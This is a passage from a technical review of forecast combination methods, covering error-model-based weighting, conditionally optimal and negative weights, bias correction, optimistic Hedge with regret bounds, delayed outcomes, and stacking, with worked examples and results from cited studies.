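Forecasters' relative standing at a single moment seems hard to predict. In *A Verifier from the Past*, Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) gave a large pretrained forecasting model several altered versions of the same history, for example with the oldest part cut off. They ranked the resulting forecasts by how they would have done on earlier parts of the data, and averaged up to three of the best with the forecast from the unaltered history. They made this choice once per dataset, and on 53 datasets it reduced the loss by 0.4% to 1.3%. They regard choosing well for each individual forecast as a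 major remaining challenge.

Doing better could reduce the loss substantially. On the same datasets, using outcomes from other parts of the test data to pick one candidate for each dataset reduced the loss by 1.4% to 4.1%, whereas picking the best candidate for each forecast with hindsight would have reduced it by 17% to 19%. Part of the larger reduction is due to chance, because the lowest of many noisy losses will be low even if all the candidates are equally skilled. An error model can at best capture the part that depends on information available when the forecasts are issued.

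## Turning predicted errors into weights

An error model supplies a predicted loss for each forecaster, and the user has to turn these numbers into weights. Four rules are common:

- give all the weight to the forecaster with the lowest predicted loss
- drop the forecasters with the highest predicted losses and average the rest
- make each weight proportional to one divided by the predicted loss, $1/\hat\ell_i$
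- use a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma\hat\ell_i}$ for some positive constant $\gamma$

The example uses three hypothetical unbiased forecasters whose squared errors are correctly predicted to be 1, 2 and 4. The table shows the weights from each rule and the mean squared error of the combined forecast, with uncorrelated errors and with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair.

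| Rule | Weights | Error, uncorrelated | Error, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.78 | 2.03 |
| Drop the worst | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Inverse loss | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.57 | 1.49 |
| Softmax, $\gamma=1$ | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.24 |
| Predicted best only | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the errors are uncorrelated, inverse-loss weights are optimal, and relying on the forecaster predicted to be best is worse than equal weights. At a correlation of 0.9, relying on that forecaster beats all the other rules. The predicted losses are the same in both columns, so the user cannot choose between the rules from those losses alone.

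The rules also respond differently to the scale of the losses, because inverse-loss weights depend on the ratios between losses and softmax weights depend on the differences. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every squared error by 3.24. This leaves inverse-loss weights unchanged but makes softmax weights much more uneven, so the user has to choose $\gamma$ again. A $\gamma$ near zero gives nearly equal weights, and a very large one puts almost all the weight on the forecaster with the lowest predicted loss. If the error model predicts the logarithm of the loss, a softmax with $\gamma=1$ is the same as the inverse-loss rule.

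A user who predicts absolute errors, as ADE does, should square them before inverting. If the two error distributions have the same shape, predicted absolute errors of 1 and 2 correspond to variances in a ratio of 1 to 4, so the right weights for uncorrelated errors are 0.8 and 0.2. Inverting the absolute errors directly gives 0.67 and 0.33.

### The conditionally optimal weight

To account for correlation, the user needs one more prediction for each pair of forecasters. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of two forecasts, and let $M_{ij}$ be the expected product of $e_i$ and $e_j$ given current information. $M_{11}$ and $M_{22}$ are the two conditional losses, and $M_{12}$ is positive when the forecasters tend to miss in the same direction. Minimising the expected squared error of the combination works as it did for the Bates-Granger weight, with these current expectations in place of the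 long-run variances and covariance. The result is the conditionally optimal weight:

$$w=\frac{M_{22}-M_{12}}{M_{11}+M_{22}-2M_{12}}.$$

The weighting formula uses expected products of errors rather than variances, so it also allows for bias. For more than two forecasters, the weights are proportional to the row sums of the inverse of $M$, the matrix of these expected products.

Suppose two forecasts contain independent noise of variance 1, and each also has a bias that current information reveals. If the first forecast is too high by 1 on average and the second is too low by 1, each has an expected squared error of 2. The biases cancel in their equal-weight average, which has an expected squared error of 0.5. If both are too high by 1, each still has an expected squared error of 2, but the average keeps the bias and has an expected squared error of 1.5. An error model that predicts each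 forecast's loss separately would produce the same output in both cases.

In these two cases equal weights are optimal, because the forecasters are symmetrical. If the second forecaster's bias is 3 instead of 1, its direction changes the best weight as well:

| Biases | $M_{11}$, $M_{22}$ | $M_{12}$ | Best weight on the first | Error, best weight | Error, inverse-loss weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
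| +1 and −1 | 2, 2 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +1 and +1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| +1 and −3 | 2, 10 | −3 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| +1 and +3 | 2, 10 | 3 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 2.50 |

In the last row, inverse-loss weights do worse than the first forecaster alone, which has an error of 2.

### What disagreement between forecasts reveals

For squared errors, the gap between the two forecasts carries the missing information. The errors differ by exactly as much as the forecasts do, because the outcome is the same for both. It follows that

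$$\big(we_1+(1-w)e_2\big)^2=we_1^2+(1-w)e_2^2-w(1-w)(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

The combined squared error is the weighted average of the individual squared errors minus a term that grows with the disagreement between the forecasts. In the example with biases of 1, the average squared gap between the forecasts is 6 when the biases are opposite and 2 when they are the same. Subtracting a quarter of that average from the individual loss of 2 again gives 0.5 and 1.5, respectively.

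*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this idea to forecasts that are probability distributions. When all the forecasters have the same expected score, the best constant weights maximise expected disagreement. If every pair of forecasters also disagrees by the same expected amount, equal weights are optimal.

Minimising the expected value of the right-hand side gives a version of the conditionally optimal weight without $M_{12}$:

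$$w=\frac12+\frac{M_{22}-M_{11}}{2(x_1-x_2)^2}.$$

Separate loss predictions are therefore enough in principle, but only if they take today's gap into account. In calm periods, forecasters A and B have mean squared errors of 1 and 4 and an average squared gap of 5, so the formula gives A the correct weight of 0.8. On a day when the forecasts differ by only 1, the same losses give A a weight of 2. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected losses on such a day are 0.84 and 1.44, which give 0.8 again. If the error models do not use the forecasts as inputs, the formula should use the average squared gap under similar conditions instead of today's.

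### Predicting signed errors

Predicting every product $M_{ij}$ directly soon becomes impractical, since 50 forecasters have 1,275 of them. Gibbs and Vasnev (2024), in *Conditionally optimal weights and forward-looking approaches to combining forecasts*, need only one prediction per forecaster, because they predict the signed error instead of its size. They split the vector of errors into a predictable part $b$, the conditional bias, and an unpredictable part with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The matrix of expected products is then

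$$M=\Sigma+bb'.$$

Here $bb'$ is the table of products of the predicted biases, which is negative wherever two forecasters will probably miss in opposite directions. The covariance $\Sigma$ is constant and comes from past data, while $b$ changes at every step. For forecasts a year ahead, the error model is a regression for each forecaster $i$ on one economic variable $z$:

$$e_{i,t+4}=c_i+\beta_i z_t+\xi_{i,t+4}.$$

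Gibbs and Vasnev explain why the errors of good forecasters can be predictable. Simple forecasting models usually beat richer ones on new data, so modellers leave out informative variables that would add too much estimation error. Those variables can still help to set the weights.

Their main theorem shows that the best weights given current information do at least as well on average as the best constant weights, because the user could always choose the constant weights at every step. The same reasoning shows that extra information never hurts, and this holds for any convex loss as well as for squared error. The guarantee requires the user to know $M$ exactly rather than estimate it.

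To limit estimation error, Gibbs and Vasnev average the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix. This technique, called shrinkage, lowers the correlations and moves the weights towards equality. If two errors each have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.9, their correlation falls to 0.72. The strength of the effect depends on the units of the errors, because the identity matrix has variances of 1 whatever the units.

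In real-time tests on model-based forecasts and surveys of professional forecasters, Gibbs and Vasnev found significant gains over standard benchmarks for inflation and other macroeconomic variables.

### Three replications on US inflation

Three econometrics students at Erasmus University Rotterdam rebuilt the method from earlier versions of the paper for their 2019 bachelor's theses and got different results. All three combined 17 simple models to forecast US inflation a year ahead.

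The closest replication is *Testing the Efficiency of Bias Predictions in Forecasting* (van Raad, 2019). It covers 1970 to early 2014 and compares three ways of using the same predicted biases: the conditionally optimal weights, a softmax of the squared predicted bias with $\gamma=5$, and choosing the forecaster with the smallest predicted bias. The table gives the root mean squared error relative to equal weights, so values below 1 mean a lower error than equal weights.

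| Variable that predicts the errors | Conditionally optimal weights | Softmax | Smallest predicted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.784 | 0.879 | 0.906 |
| Unemployment gap | 0.903 | 0.909 | 0.928 |
| Output gap | 0.873 | 0.959 | 1.019 |
| GDP growth gap | 0.927 | 0.971 | 1.006 |
| GDP growth | 0.964 | 0.987 | 1.031 |

For all five variables, the weights that use the covariances do best, the softmax comes second, and choosing one forecaster does worst. The softmax probably does worse than the covariance weights because it ignores both the unpredictable part of each forecaster's error and the direction of the forecaster's bias.

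Equal weights were a weak benchmark here. A simple forecast that inflation will equal its average over the past year had a relative error of 0.962, and four of the five conditionally optimal combinations beat it. Van Raad also used revised data for the variables that predict the errors, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Such revisions accounted for most of the apparent gain in Zhu and Timmermann's test of inflation forecasts.

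The order was the same for the unemployment rate. Conditionally optimal weights had relative errors of 0.84 to 0.88, the softmax 0.92 to 0.98 and the single choice 1.03 to 1.16. But the best individual model, chosen in hindsight, had a relative error of 0.863 and beat all but one of the combinations. Much of the gain over equal weights may have come from giving less weight to four poor models in the pool, which made the average less accurate.

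The next replication did not find the gains. Van der Wal (2019), in *Conditionally Optimal Weights and Forward-Looking Approaches to Combining Forecasts*, fitted the models on a rolling window of 40 quarters and used revised data throughout. From 1971 to early 2019, the conditionally optimal weights had errors 0.5% to 9% higher than equal weights. Letting the covariance matrix change over time increased the errors further.

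In the turbulent years from 1971 to 1982, the weights with a constant covariance matrix had errors 7% to 13% lower than those of equal weights. Their errors were 8% to 19% higher from 1983 to 2007 and 19% to 99% higher after 2007. None of the combinations was significantly better than equal weights in any period.

The method probably suffered because each regression was fitted to only the latest 20 errors, and because those errors came from the same quarters van der Wal used to fit the forecasting models. ADE avoids the second problem by using out-of-sample errors.

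### Correcting forecasts instead of weighting them

If an error model can predict that a forecast will be 1 too high, the user could subtract 1. In theory, such corrections would make the weights unnecessary. A theorem in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, by Chu-An Liu and Andrey Vasnev, shows that correcting any forecast by its expected error, given everything known at the time, yields the conditional mean of the outcome. All the corrected forecasts would therefore be identical, and no other forecast based on the same information could have a lower expected squared error.

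Correcting forecasts can also help when weighting them can't. For example, if both forecasters are too high by 1, no set of non-negative weights can remove the bias, but correcting both forecasts reduces the error of their average from 1.5 to 0.5.

The trouble is noise in the predicted bias. Let $b^2$ be the average squared bias and $v$ the variance of the error made in predicting it. Subtracting the whole predicted bias replaces $b^2$ with $v$, so it helps only if $v<b^2$. Subtracting a fraction $k$ leaves

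$$(1-k)^2b^2+k^2v,$$

if the noise is unrelated to the bias. With $k=0.5$, this is smaller than $b^2$ whenever $v<3b^2$, so correcting by half tolerates three times as much noise. The best fraction is $b^2/(b^2+v)$.

Non-negative weights also limit the damage, because they keep the combined forecast between the lowest and highest individual forecasts, however wrong the predicted biases are. A forecast corrected for its predicted bias can fall outside that range.

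Van der Wal's results show the effect of noise on single forecasts. Correcting each model with a bias predicted from the output gap increased the error of 12 of the 17 models. Combining the corrected forecasts with Bates-Granger weights gave errors from 3% below to 32% above those of equal weights, depending on which variable predicted the bias. Conditionally optimal weights gave a much narrower range.

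In the third replication, *Combining forecast with the use of the bias from the models* (van de Kamp, 2019), correction did slightly better than weighting. Van de Kamp chose the variable for predicting the bias separately for each model and quarter. From late 1970 to early 2019, conditionally optimal weights had 90.0% of the error of equal weights, and bias correction followed by optimal weights had 88.5%. Neither gain was statistically significant. The evidence therefore does not show that weighting always makes better use of a predicted bias, but correction depends more than weighting on the quality of the prediction.

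### Correcting the combined forecast

Correcting the combined forecast requires only one prediction instead of one for each forecaster, and averaging has already removed part of the noise. Liu and Vasnev's correction adds half of the last error of the equal-weight combination to the next combined forecast:

$$\hat y_{t+1}^{\text{corrected}}=\hat y_{t+1}+0.5\,(y_t-\hat y_t).$$

They tested the correction on the airline passenger data that Bates and Granger used in 1969, the example that started the field. The better of the two original forecasts had a mean squared error of 188, the plain average had 150 and the corrected average had 103. Correcting the average reduced the error more than averaging did. The errors of the average had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next.

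If the errors have mean zero, a constant variance $s^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between successive steps, the corrected error has variance $s^2(1.25-\rho)$. The correction helps when $\rho$ is above 0.25. At $\rho = 0.54$, it should reduce the mean squared error by 29%, close to the 31% reduction in the airline data.

Liu and Vasnev recommend a factor of about 0.5 as a starting point for the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Correction also made Bates-Granger weights, which had done poorly on new data, competitive. The gains largely disappeared for forecasts a year ahead, because the last known error is then a year old. Gibbs and Vasnev's economic variables are more current, which reduces this problem.

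The correction assumes that errors remain correlated over time. In one simulation, Liu and Vasnev made the errors of two forecasters much less persistent halfway through 120 steps. In the second half, the correction with a fixed factor of 0.5 raised the mean squared error by 11%, and a version that estimated the factor from past data raised it by 21%. When persistence rose instead, the fixed factor reduced the error by 45% and the estimated one by 38%. The fixed factor did better in both cases because it did not have to adapt.

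Correcting A's and B's forecasts based on their past errors would not help, because neither forecaster is biased in calm or turbulent conditions. Only the size of their errors is predictable, and that can improve the combined forecast only through the weights. A weighted average can still be seen as a correction based on the other forecast, since $0.8x_A+0.2x_B$ is A's forecast moved a fifth of the way towards B's.

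### Negative weights

In the example with biases of +1 and +3, the best weight on the second forecaster is −0.17. Suppose the outcome is 20 and the forecasts are 21 and 23. The weights 1.17 and −0.17 give about 20.67, which is closer to the outcome than either forecast. Both forecasts are too high, and the second is higher, so giving it a negative weight moves the combined forecast below the first.

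Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, show that this happens more easily with predicted biases than with the classic Bates-Granger weights. The classic weights turn negative only at high correlations, but with predicted biases the first forecaster's weight can be negative even if the unpredictable parts of the errors are uncorrelated, provided that

$$b_1b_2>\sigma_2^2+b_2^2,$$

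where $\sigma_2^2$ is the variance of the unpredictable part of the second forecaster's error. Both biases must therefore have the same sign, and the first must be the larger.

Negative weights are hard to estimate. If two forecasters' errors are perfectly correlated and have standard deviations of 1.1 and 1, the best weight on the first forecaster is −10. If the first standard deviation is 0.9 instead, the best weight is +10. An error of 0.2 in estimating one standard deviation can therefore reverse the signs of both weights. Radchenko and colleagues also show that the variance of a weight estimated by regression is proportional to $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the forecasts. At a correlation of 0.9, this variance is more than five times as large as at zero.

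The usual remedy is trimming, which sets negative weights to zero. This makes the weights less variable but biases them. Radchenko and colleagues argue that zero is an arbitrary limit and propose choosing the lowest permitted weight by testing several values on past data. In one of their examples, three forecasters have error variances of 1, 3 and 5, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.9. The optimal weights are about 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4, which give an error variance of 0.46. If negative weights are not allowed, the first forecaster gets all the weight and the variance is 1. A limit of −0.1 gives weights of 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1 and a variance of 0.73, so allowing slightly negative weights achieves half of the possible reduction in variance.

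Radchenko and colleagues tested the flexible limit on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. In the best cases, its errors were lower than those of equal weights by over 20% when forecasting unemployment, by as much as 20% for GDP growth and by over 10% for inflation. The weights came from past errors, so the test does not show whether negative weights based on predicted biases would do as well.

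### How far to trust a prediction

Suppose an error model predicts which of A and B will do better at the next step and is right with probability $q$. The forecaster it picks has a mean squared error of 1 if the prediction is right and 4 if it is wrong. A user who trusts the prediction completely gives the predicted winner a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and has an expected squared error of

$$0.8q+2.6(1-q)=2.6-1.8q.$$

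This is below the error of 1.25 from equal weights only if $q$ exceeds 0.75. Putting all the weight on the predicted winner gives an error of $4-3q$, which beats equal weights only if the prediction is right more than about 92% of the time.

A more cautious user can gain from much weaker predictions. The predicted winner has an expected loss of $4-3q$ and the other forecaster $1+3q$. Their errors are uncorrelated, so inverse-loss weights are optimal, and the best weight on the predicted winner is

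$$w=\frac{1+3q}{5}.$$

| Probability that the prediction is right | Best weight on the predicted winner | Error, best weight | Error, full trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The best weight improves on equal weights for any $q$ above 0.5, but only by $1.8(q-0.5)^2$. At $q=0.6$ that is about 1.4% of the error of equal weights. A prediction has to be right much more than half the time to make a noticeable difference.

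If an error model predicts average losses accurately, its predictions already reflect the uncertainty about which forecaster will do better. At $q=0.6$ it would predict losses of 2.2 and 2.8 instead of 1 and 4, and the inverse-loss rule would turn them into weights of 0.56 and 0.44. Rules that stretch small differences, such as ADE's rescaling, push the weights apart again. To check for overconfidence, a user can regress actual loss differences on predicted ones, using only out-of-sample predictions. If the slope is 0.5, the predicted differences are twice as large as they should be and can be halved.

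The same caution applies to weights that are right on average but noisy. Estimated weights for A and B do no better than equal weights once the estimates' standard deviation reaches 0.3, according to the formula from Claeskens and colleagues. At that level of noise, moving only halfway from equal weights to the estimated weights still reduces the error from 1.25 to 1.025, or by 18%.

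## Joining predicted losses to the record of past losses

An error model can fail badly in conditions absent from its training data. Rules such as EWA react late, but a regret bound limits how badly they can do on any data. A user can combine the two by adding each forecaster's predicted next loss to its past losses, as if it had already happened.

### Optimistic Hedge

Hedge is another name for EWA, whose weights depend on each forecaster's total past loss $L_{i,t}$. Optimistic Hedge adds the predicted loss $\hat\ell_{i,t+1}$ to that total:

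$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{e^{-\eta\left(L_{i,t}+\hat\ell_{i,t+1}\right)}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta\left(L_{j,t}+\hat\ell_{j,t+1}\right)}} .$$

The rule is optimistic in that it treats the predicted losses as correct. Once the outcome is known, the actual loss replaces the predicted one, so the error model's mistakes never build up in the total. If the predicted losses are the same for every forecaster, the rule reduces to EWA.

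Suppose A and B have gone through twenty steps, half of them calm, and their total losses are 50 and 52. With $\eta=0.5$, EWA gives A a weight of 0.73. The error model then predicts turbulence, with losses of 4 for A and 1 for B. Adding these losses brings the totals to 54 and 53, and A's weight falls to 0.38. If turbulence comes, the ensemble's expected squared error is 0.96 instead of 2.21. If the actual losses are 3 and 2, they replace the predicted ones, and the next update starts from totals of 53 and 54.

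### The regret bound

Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012), in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, analysed a general family of such rules. For optimistic Hedge, their result gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i w_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t}-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i,t}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\left(\ell_{i,t}-\hat\ell_{i,t}\right)^2 .$$

The left side is the weighted average of the forecasters' losses, summed over time, minus the total loss of the best single forecaster. For squared or absolute error, the combined forecast's loss never exceeds that weighted average, so the bound also holds for the combined forecast.

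The first term on the right is the extra loss from starting without knowing which forecaster is best. It grows slowly with the number of forecasters and shrinks as the learning rate rises. The second term sums the squares of the error model's largest prediction error at each step. It grows with the learning rate because a higher rate makes the weights respond more strongly to wrong predictions.

Adding the same amount to every predicted loss leaves the weights unchanged, so a prediction error shared by all forecasters has no effect. Half the gap between the highest and lowest signed prediction errors at a step can therefore replace the largest absolute prediction error at that step.

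With the best learning rate, the bound is $\sqrt{2S\ln N}$, where $S$ is the sum of squared misses. For ten forecasters, 1,000 steps and losses between 0 and 4, the bound is 136 without predictions, the same as for plain EWA. It falls to 34 if every miss is at most 0.5, and rises to 271, only double, if the predictions are as wrong as possible. Nobody knows $S$ in advance, but Rakhlin and Sridharan show that adjusting the learning rate as the misses accumulate gives nearly the same bound.

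The suggested predictions are simple ones, such as the last loss, the average past loss or the loss one season earlier. The theory also allows any other prediction made before the outcome is known, including one from an error model.

Individual losses are so noisy that even an excellent error model improves the bound only a little. For A and B, predicting the mean loss difference perfectly lowers the average squared miss from 10.75 to 8.5, which lowers the bound by 11%. The actual gain can be larger, because the bound has to hold for any sequence of losses.

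### When the record outweighs the prediction

Optimistic Hedge still lags after a long calm spell. If the error model correctly predicts losses of 4 and 1 after 100 calm steps, A's lead in total loss shrinks only from 300 to 297, and A keeps almost all the weight. Even if the rule counted only the last five steps, the prediction would cut the lead only from 15 to 12. The bound permits this because it compares the rule with the best single forecaster, which is still A.

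A better arrangement for sudden switches is to set weights from the error model alone, treat the combined forecast as one more forecaster, and run EWA on the enlarged pool. The Allora network similarly weights the output of its error models by their past regrets.

For A and B, a perfect error model gives a combination with a mean squared error of 0.8 in all conditions. After 100 calm steps, the combination's total loss is 20 lower than A's, so with $\eta=0.1$, EWA on A, B and the combination gives the combination a weight of 0.88 and A most of the rest. At the switch, the combination shifts its weight towards B, and EWA's error is about 0.85. EWA on A and B alone would have an error of about 4.

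This arrangement keeps the EWA guarantee that the total loss cannot exceed that of the best member of the pool by more than the bound, whether that member is a single forecaster or the error model's combination. Adding one member to a pool of ten raises the bound by 2%.

### Outcomes that arrive late

A user who issues a week-ahead forecast every day does not yet know how the previous six turned out. The usual regret guarantees do not cover this delay. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues, 2021) extends optimistic rules to handle it.

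If the losses of the last $D$ forecasts are missing, the Hedge version of their rule is

$$w_{i,t+1}\propto e^{-\eta\left(L_{i,t-D}+H_{i,t+1}\right)},$$

where the "hint" $H_{i,t+1}$ is a guess at the sum of the $D$ missing losses and the next one. For the week-ahead forecasts, it covers seven losses. A prediction of turbulence for all seven days would shift the difference between A's and B's totals by 21, so predictions have more influence when outcomes arrive late.

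Flaspohler and colleagues noticed that this rule produces exactly the same weights as the ordinary optimistic rule would if it used every past loss and a prediction equal to the hint minus the missing losses. Any bound for the optimistic rule therefore also applies when outcomes are delayed.

With a well-chosen learning rate, the regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{(D+1)T}$, so a six-day delay multiplies the bound by about 2.6. Accurate hints can remove much of this penalty. Poor hints do limited harm, because a large hint error adds to the bound in proportion to its size instead of its square.

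The main test used six models that forecast temperature and precipitation in the western United States three to six weeks ahead. The models issued 26 forecasts a year from 2011 to 2020, and the outcomes of the previous two or three forecasts were always still unknown when a new one was issued. For each missing step, the hint repeated the latest known loss information. Flaspohler and colleagues compared several rules, including AdaHedgeD, a version of Hedge that sets its own learning rate, and DORM+, which weights forecasters by their accumulated positive regrets and has no learning rate to set.

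| Target | AdaHedgeD | DORM+ | Best single model over the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation, weeks 3–4 | 21.726 | 21.675 | 21.973 |
| Precipitation, weeks 5–6 | 21.868 | 21.838 | 21.993 |
| Temperature, weeks 3–4 | 2.273 | 2.247 | 2.253 |
| Temperature, weeks 5–6 | 2.316 | 2.303 | 2.270 |

DORM+ had a root mean squared error 0.3% to 1.4% lower than that of the best model on three targets and 1.5% higher on the fourth, although the best model could be identified only in hindsight. An older remedy for delay runs $D+1$ separate copies of the rule that take turns, so that each copy's last loss is always available before its next turn. It did slightly worse than DORM+ on every target, since each copy learns from only a fraction of the 26 forecasts.

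Flaspohler and colleagues also used a second copy of DORM+ to learn how to mix four hints: repeating the latest loss information, using older loss information, averaging all of it, and no hint. For precipitation in weeks 3–4, several hints did better than no hint. The learned mixture avoided the worst hint in every year but did not do better than repeating the latest information. The hints used only past losses, so the experiment did not test an error model that uses current conditions. Flaspohler and colleagues propose hints based on meteorological knowledge as future work.

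### Regret bounds and equal weights

A regret bound is relative to a benchmark, which is the best single forecaster for some rules and the best fixed weights for others. Equal weights are one choice of fixed weights, so a rule with little regret against the best fixed weights cannot do much worse than equal weights. The bound does not guarantee that the rule will do better than equal weights, though.

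The protection is also weak over short periods. For six forecasters and 26 forecasts, with no delay, the EWA bound allows the average loss to exceed the best forecaster's by 19% of the largest possible loss. That is far more than the real differences between most pools of forecasters.

*SubseasonalClimateUSA* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, 2021) compared AdaHedgeD with equal weights for combining three corrected forecasting models over the contiguous United States, with a forecast every Wednesday from 2011 to 2020. The table gives the percentage reduction in root mean squared error relative to a corrected version of the US operational model, and the skill, which is 100 times the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the normal climate.

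| Target | Error reduction, equal weights | Error reduction, AdaHedgeD | Skill, equal weights | Skill, AdaHedgeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, weeks 3–4 | 6.47 | 6.67 | 33.58 | 33.27 |
| Temperature, weeks 5–6 | 7.55 | 7.67 | 30.56 | 30.06 |
| Precipitation, weeks 3–4 | 9.47 | 9.51 | 18.94 | 18.86 |
| Precipitation, weeks 5–6 | 9.05 | 9.04 | 18.35 | 17.91 |

The errors are almost identical, and equal weights have slightly higher skill on all four targets. The three models were about equally accurate, so any weighting rule could improve little on equal weights.

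Other bounds use a changing sequence of weights as the benchmark and add a term that grows with the total distance the weights move. They are useful when the best weights drift slowly or jump rarely. If the best weights change greatly at every step, the added term becomes too large for the bound to be useful.

### Rules that react faster

Three recent methods reduce the lag without predicting losses. They keep a long record of past losses and add something that responds quickly to the latest errors.

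*OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) combines forecasts from two neural networks. One forecasts each variable from its own past, and the other also uses the relationships between variables. EWA supplies weights that change slowly. A small additional network uses the latest weighted forecasts and the outcome to compute a short-term correction. The method adds this correction to the EWA weights and then rescales them.

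Zhang and colleagues describe the correction as reinforcement learning, but they train the small network to reduce the error of the combined forecast. They then use the latest correction for the next forecast, reasoning that conditions change gradually. OneNet therefore learns to react to the last step and cannot anticipate a switch.

Averaged over four datasets and three horizons, the mean squared error was 0.747 for OneNet, 0.797 for the slow weights alone and 0.918 for equal weights. Most of the difference comes from one electricity dataset with much larger errors than the others. On the other three, OneNet's average error was 3% lower than that of equal weights, and the slow weights' average error was 5% higher.

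In the test, all the outcomes of a forecast, up to 48 steps ahead, were also known before the next round. A user who issues a new forecast at every step would not know most of those outcomes yet, so the correction would have to use older information.

In *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025) combine a large pretrained forecasting model with a small linear one that they refit every 200 steps. They compute two sets of EWA weights, a slow set from the whole record and a fast set from the last five updates. A third EWA rule then mixes the two sets according to how well each has done, and all three rules use only past losses.

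The combination improved all five pretrained models on every dataset tested. Much of the improvement comes from adding the linear model, which learns patterns specific to each series. To measure how much weighting by past losses helped, Lee and colleagues compared the full method with equal weights on nine datasets, averaging results over the pretrained models. Equal weights had errors 0.1% to 4% higher on eight datasets and 12% higher on the ninth. Using only the slow or only the fast weights raised the error by about 1% at most, so mixing the two speeds added little.

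*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026) presents MELO, which uses 16 memory lengths instead of choosing one. For each length, MELO regresses past outcomes on all the forecasters' forecasts and a constant, giving recent data more weight, to produce a corrected forecast. MLpol then combines the corrected forecasts with the original ones.

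Unlike non-negative weights, the regressions can correct a mistake that all the forecasters share, such as predicting too much demand after a sudden fall.

MELO's bound limits its extra loss relative to both the best original forecaster and a changing sequence of regression coefficients. For a memory of $h$ steps, the bound on extra loss relative to the sequence has one term proportional to $T/h$, from estimating coefficients on little data, and another proportional to $hP$, where $P$ is the total movement of the coefficients. The memory length that minimizes their sum is proportional to $\sqrt{T/P}$, so it halves when the coefficients move four times as much.

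In the main test, Wang, Goude and Yao forecast French daily electricity demand from January 2019 to mid-January 2021, a period that includes the first COVID-19 lockdown. They trained seven forecasters on data from 2012 to 2018 and did not retrain them. They gave the forecasters actual temperatures instead of temperature forecasts, so errors in real use would be larger. For comparison, they ran TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data, every day on all the data available so far, with and without an index of government COVID policies. The table gives root mean squared errors in megawatts.

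| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLpol on the seven forecasters | 690.5 | 2452.7 | 907.0 | 1004.0 |
| Best single memory length, chosen in hindsight | 657.9 | 1168.3 | 585.4 | 687.5 |
| MELO | 623.1 | 1086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |
| TabICL | 670.3 | 2943.6 | 687.4 | 1036.2 |
| TabICL with the policy index | 668.0 | 1132.6 | 699.5 | 723.4 |

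MELO reduced the error by 35% over the whole period and by 56% during the lockdown, compared with applying MLpol to the original forecasters. The best memory length was about 1,000 days before the lockdown, about 44 days during it and over 3,000 days afterwards. As the lockdown began, MLpol quickly moved weight to the regressions with short memories.

Like the other two methods, MELO reacts to errors that have already happened. Its gains also depend on the pool of forecasters, and were below 0.5% on two other datasets where the forecasters made nearly the same errors.

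The policy index, which provides information about current conditions, cut TabICL's lockdown error by 62%, almost to the level that MELO reached from past errors alone. Combining the two sources of information also helped. Adding the forecast from TabICL with the policy index to MELO's pool lowered the overall error from 655.8 to 621.1, and using that forecast in the regressions as well lowered the error to 601.9.

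## Learning the weights directly

The regressions inside MELO find the coefficients that would have brought the combined forecast closest to past outcomes, without estimating how accurate each forecaster is. Many other methods learn weights this way, and some let the weights depend on current conditions. Given a measure of turbulence, such a method can learn to weight A at 0.8 and B at 0.2 in calm periods, and to reverse those weights in turbulent ones, without predicting a loss. It can therefore avoid the lag of past-error weighting, as an error model can.

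### Stacking

Stacking, which David Wolpert introduced in 1992, trains a second model (the stacker) to turn the forecasters' forecasts into a combined forecast. The simplest stacker is a linear regression, which picks the weights that minimise

$$\sum_s\Big(y_s-\sum_i w_i x_{i,s}\Big)^2$$

over past steps. If the weights add up to one, each term is the square of the weighted sum of the forecasters' errors, so errors that cancel lower the total. The regression thus allows for correlations without estimating them separately. In effect it computes the Bates-Granger weight from a sample, with the same estimation error.

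A nonlinear stacker, such as a set of boosted trees, has no explicit weights. It can follow one forecaster when the forecasts are low and another when they are high.

Like an error model, a stacker must learn from out-of-sample forecasts, or it will favour whichever forecaster fits its training data most closely. In *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) hold out the last five windows of each series, each as long as the forecast horizon. They train every forecaster on the data before each window and fit the stacker on the resulting forecasts.

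The user must also decide how many weights to fit. If 11 forecasters each predict nine quantiles for each of the next 24 hours, a separate weight for every forecaster, quantile and hour would make 2,376 weights per series. With five held-out stretches, the 11 weights for each quantile and hour would be fitted to only five outcomes. Most stackers therefore share weights across hours, quantiles or series.

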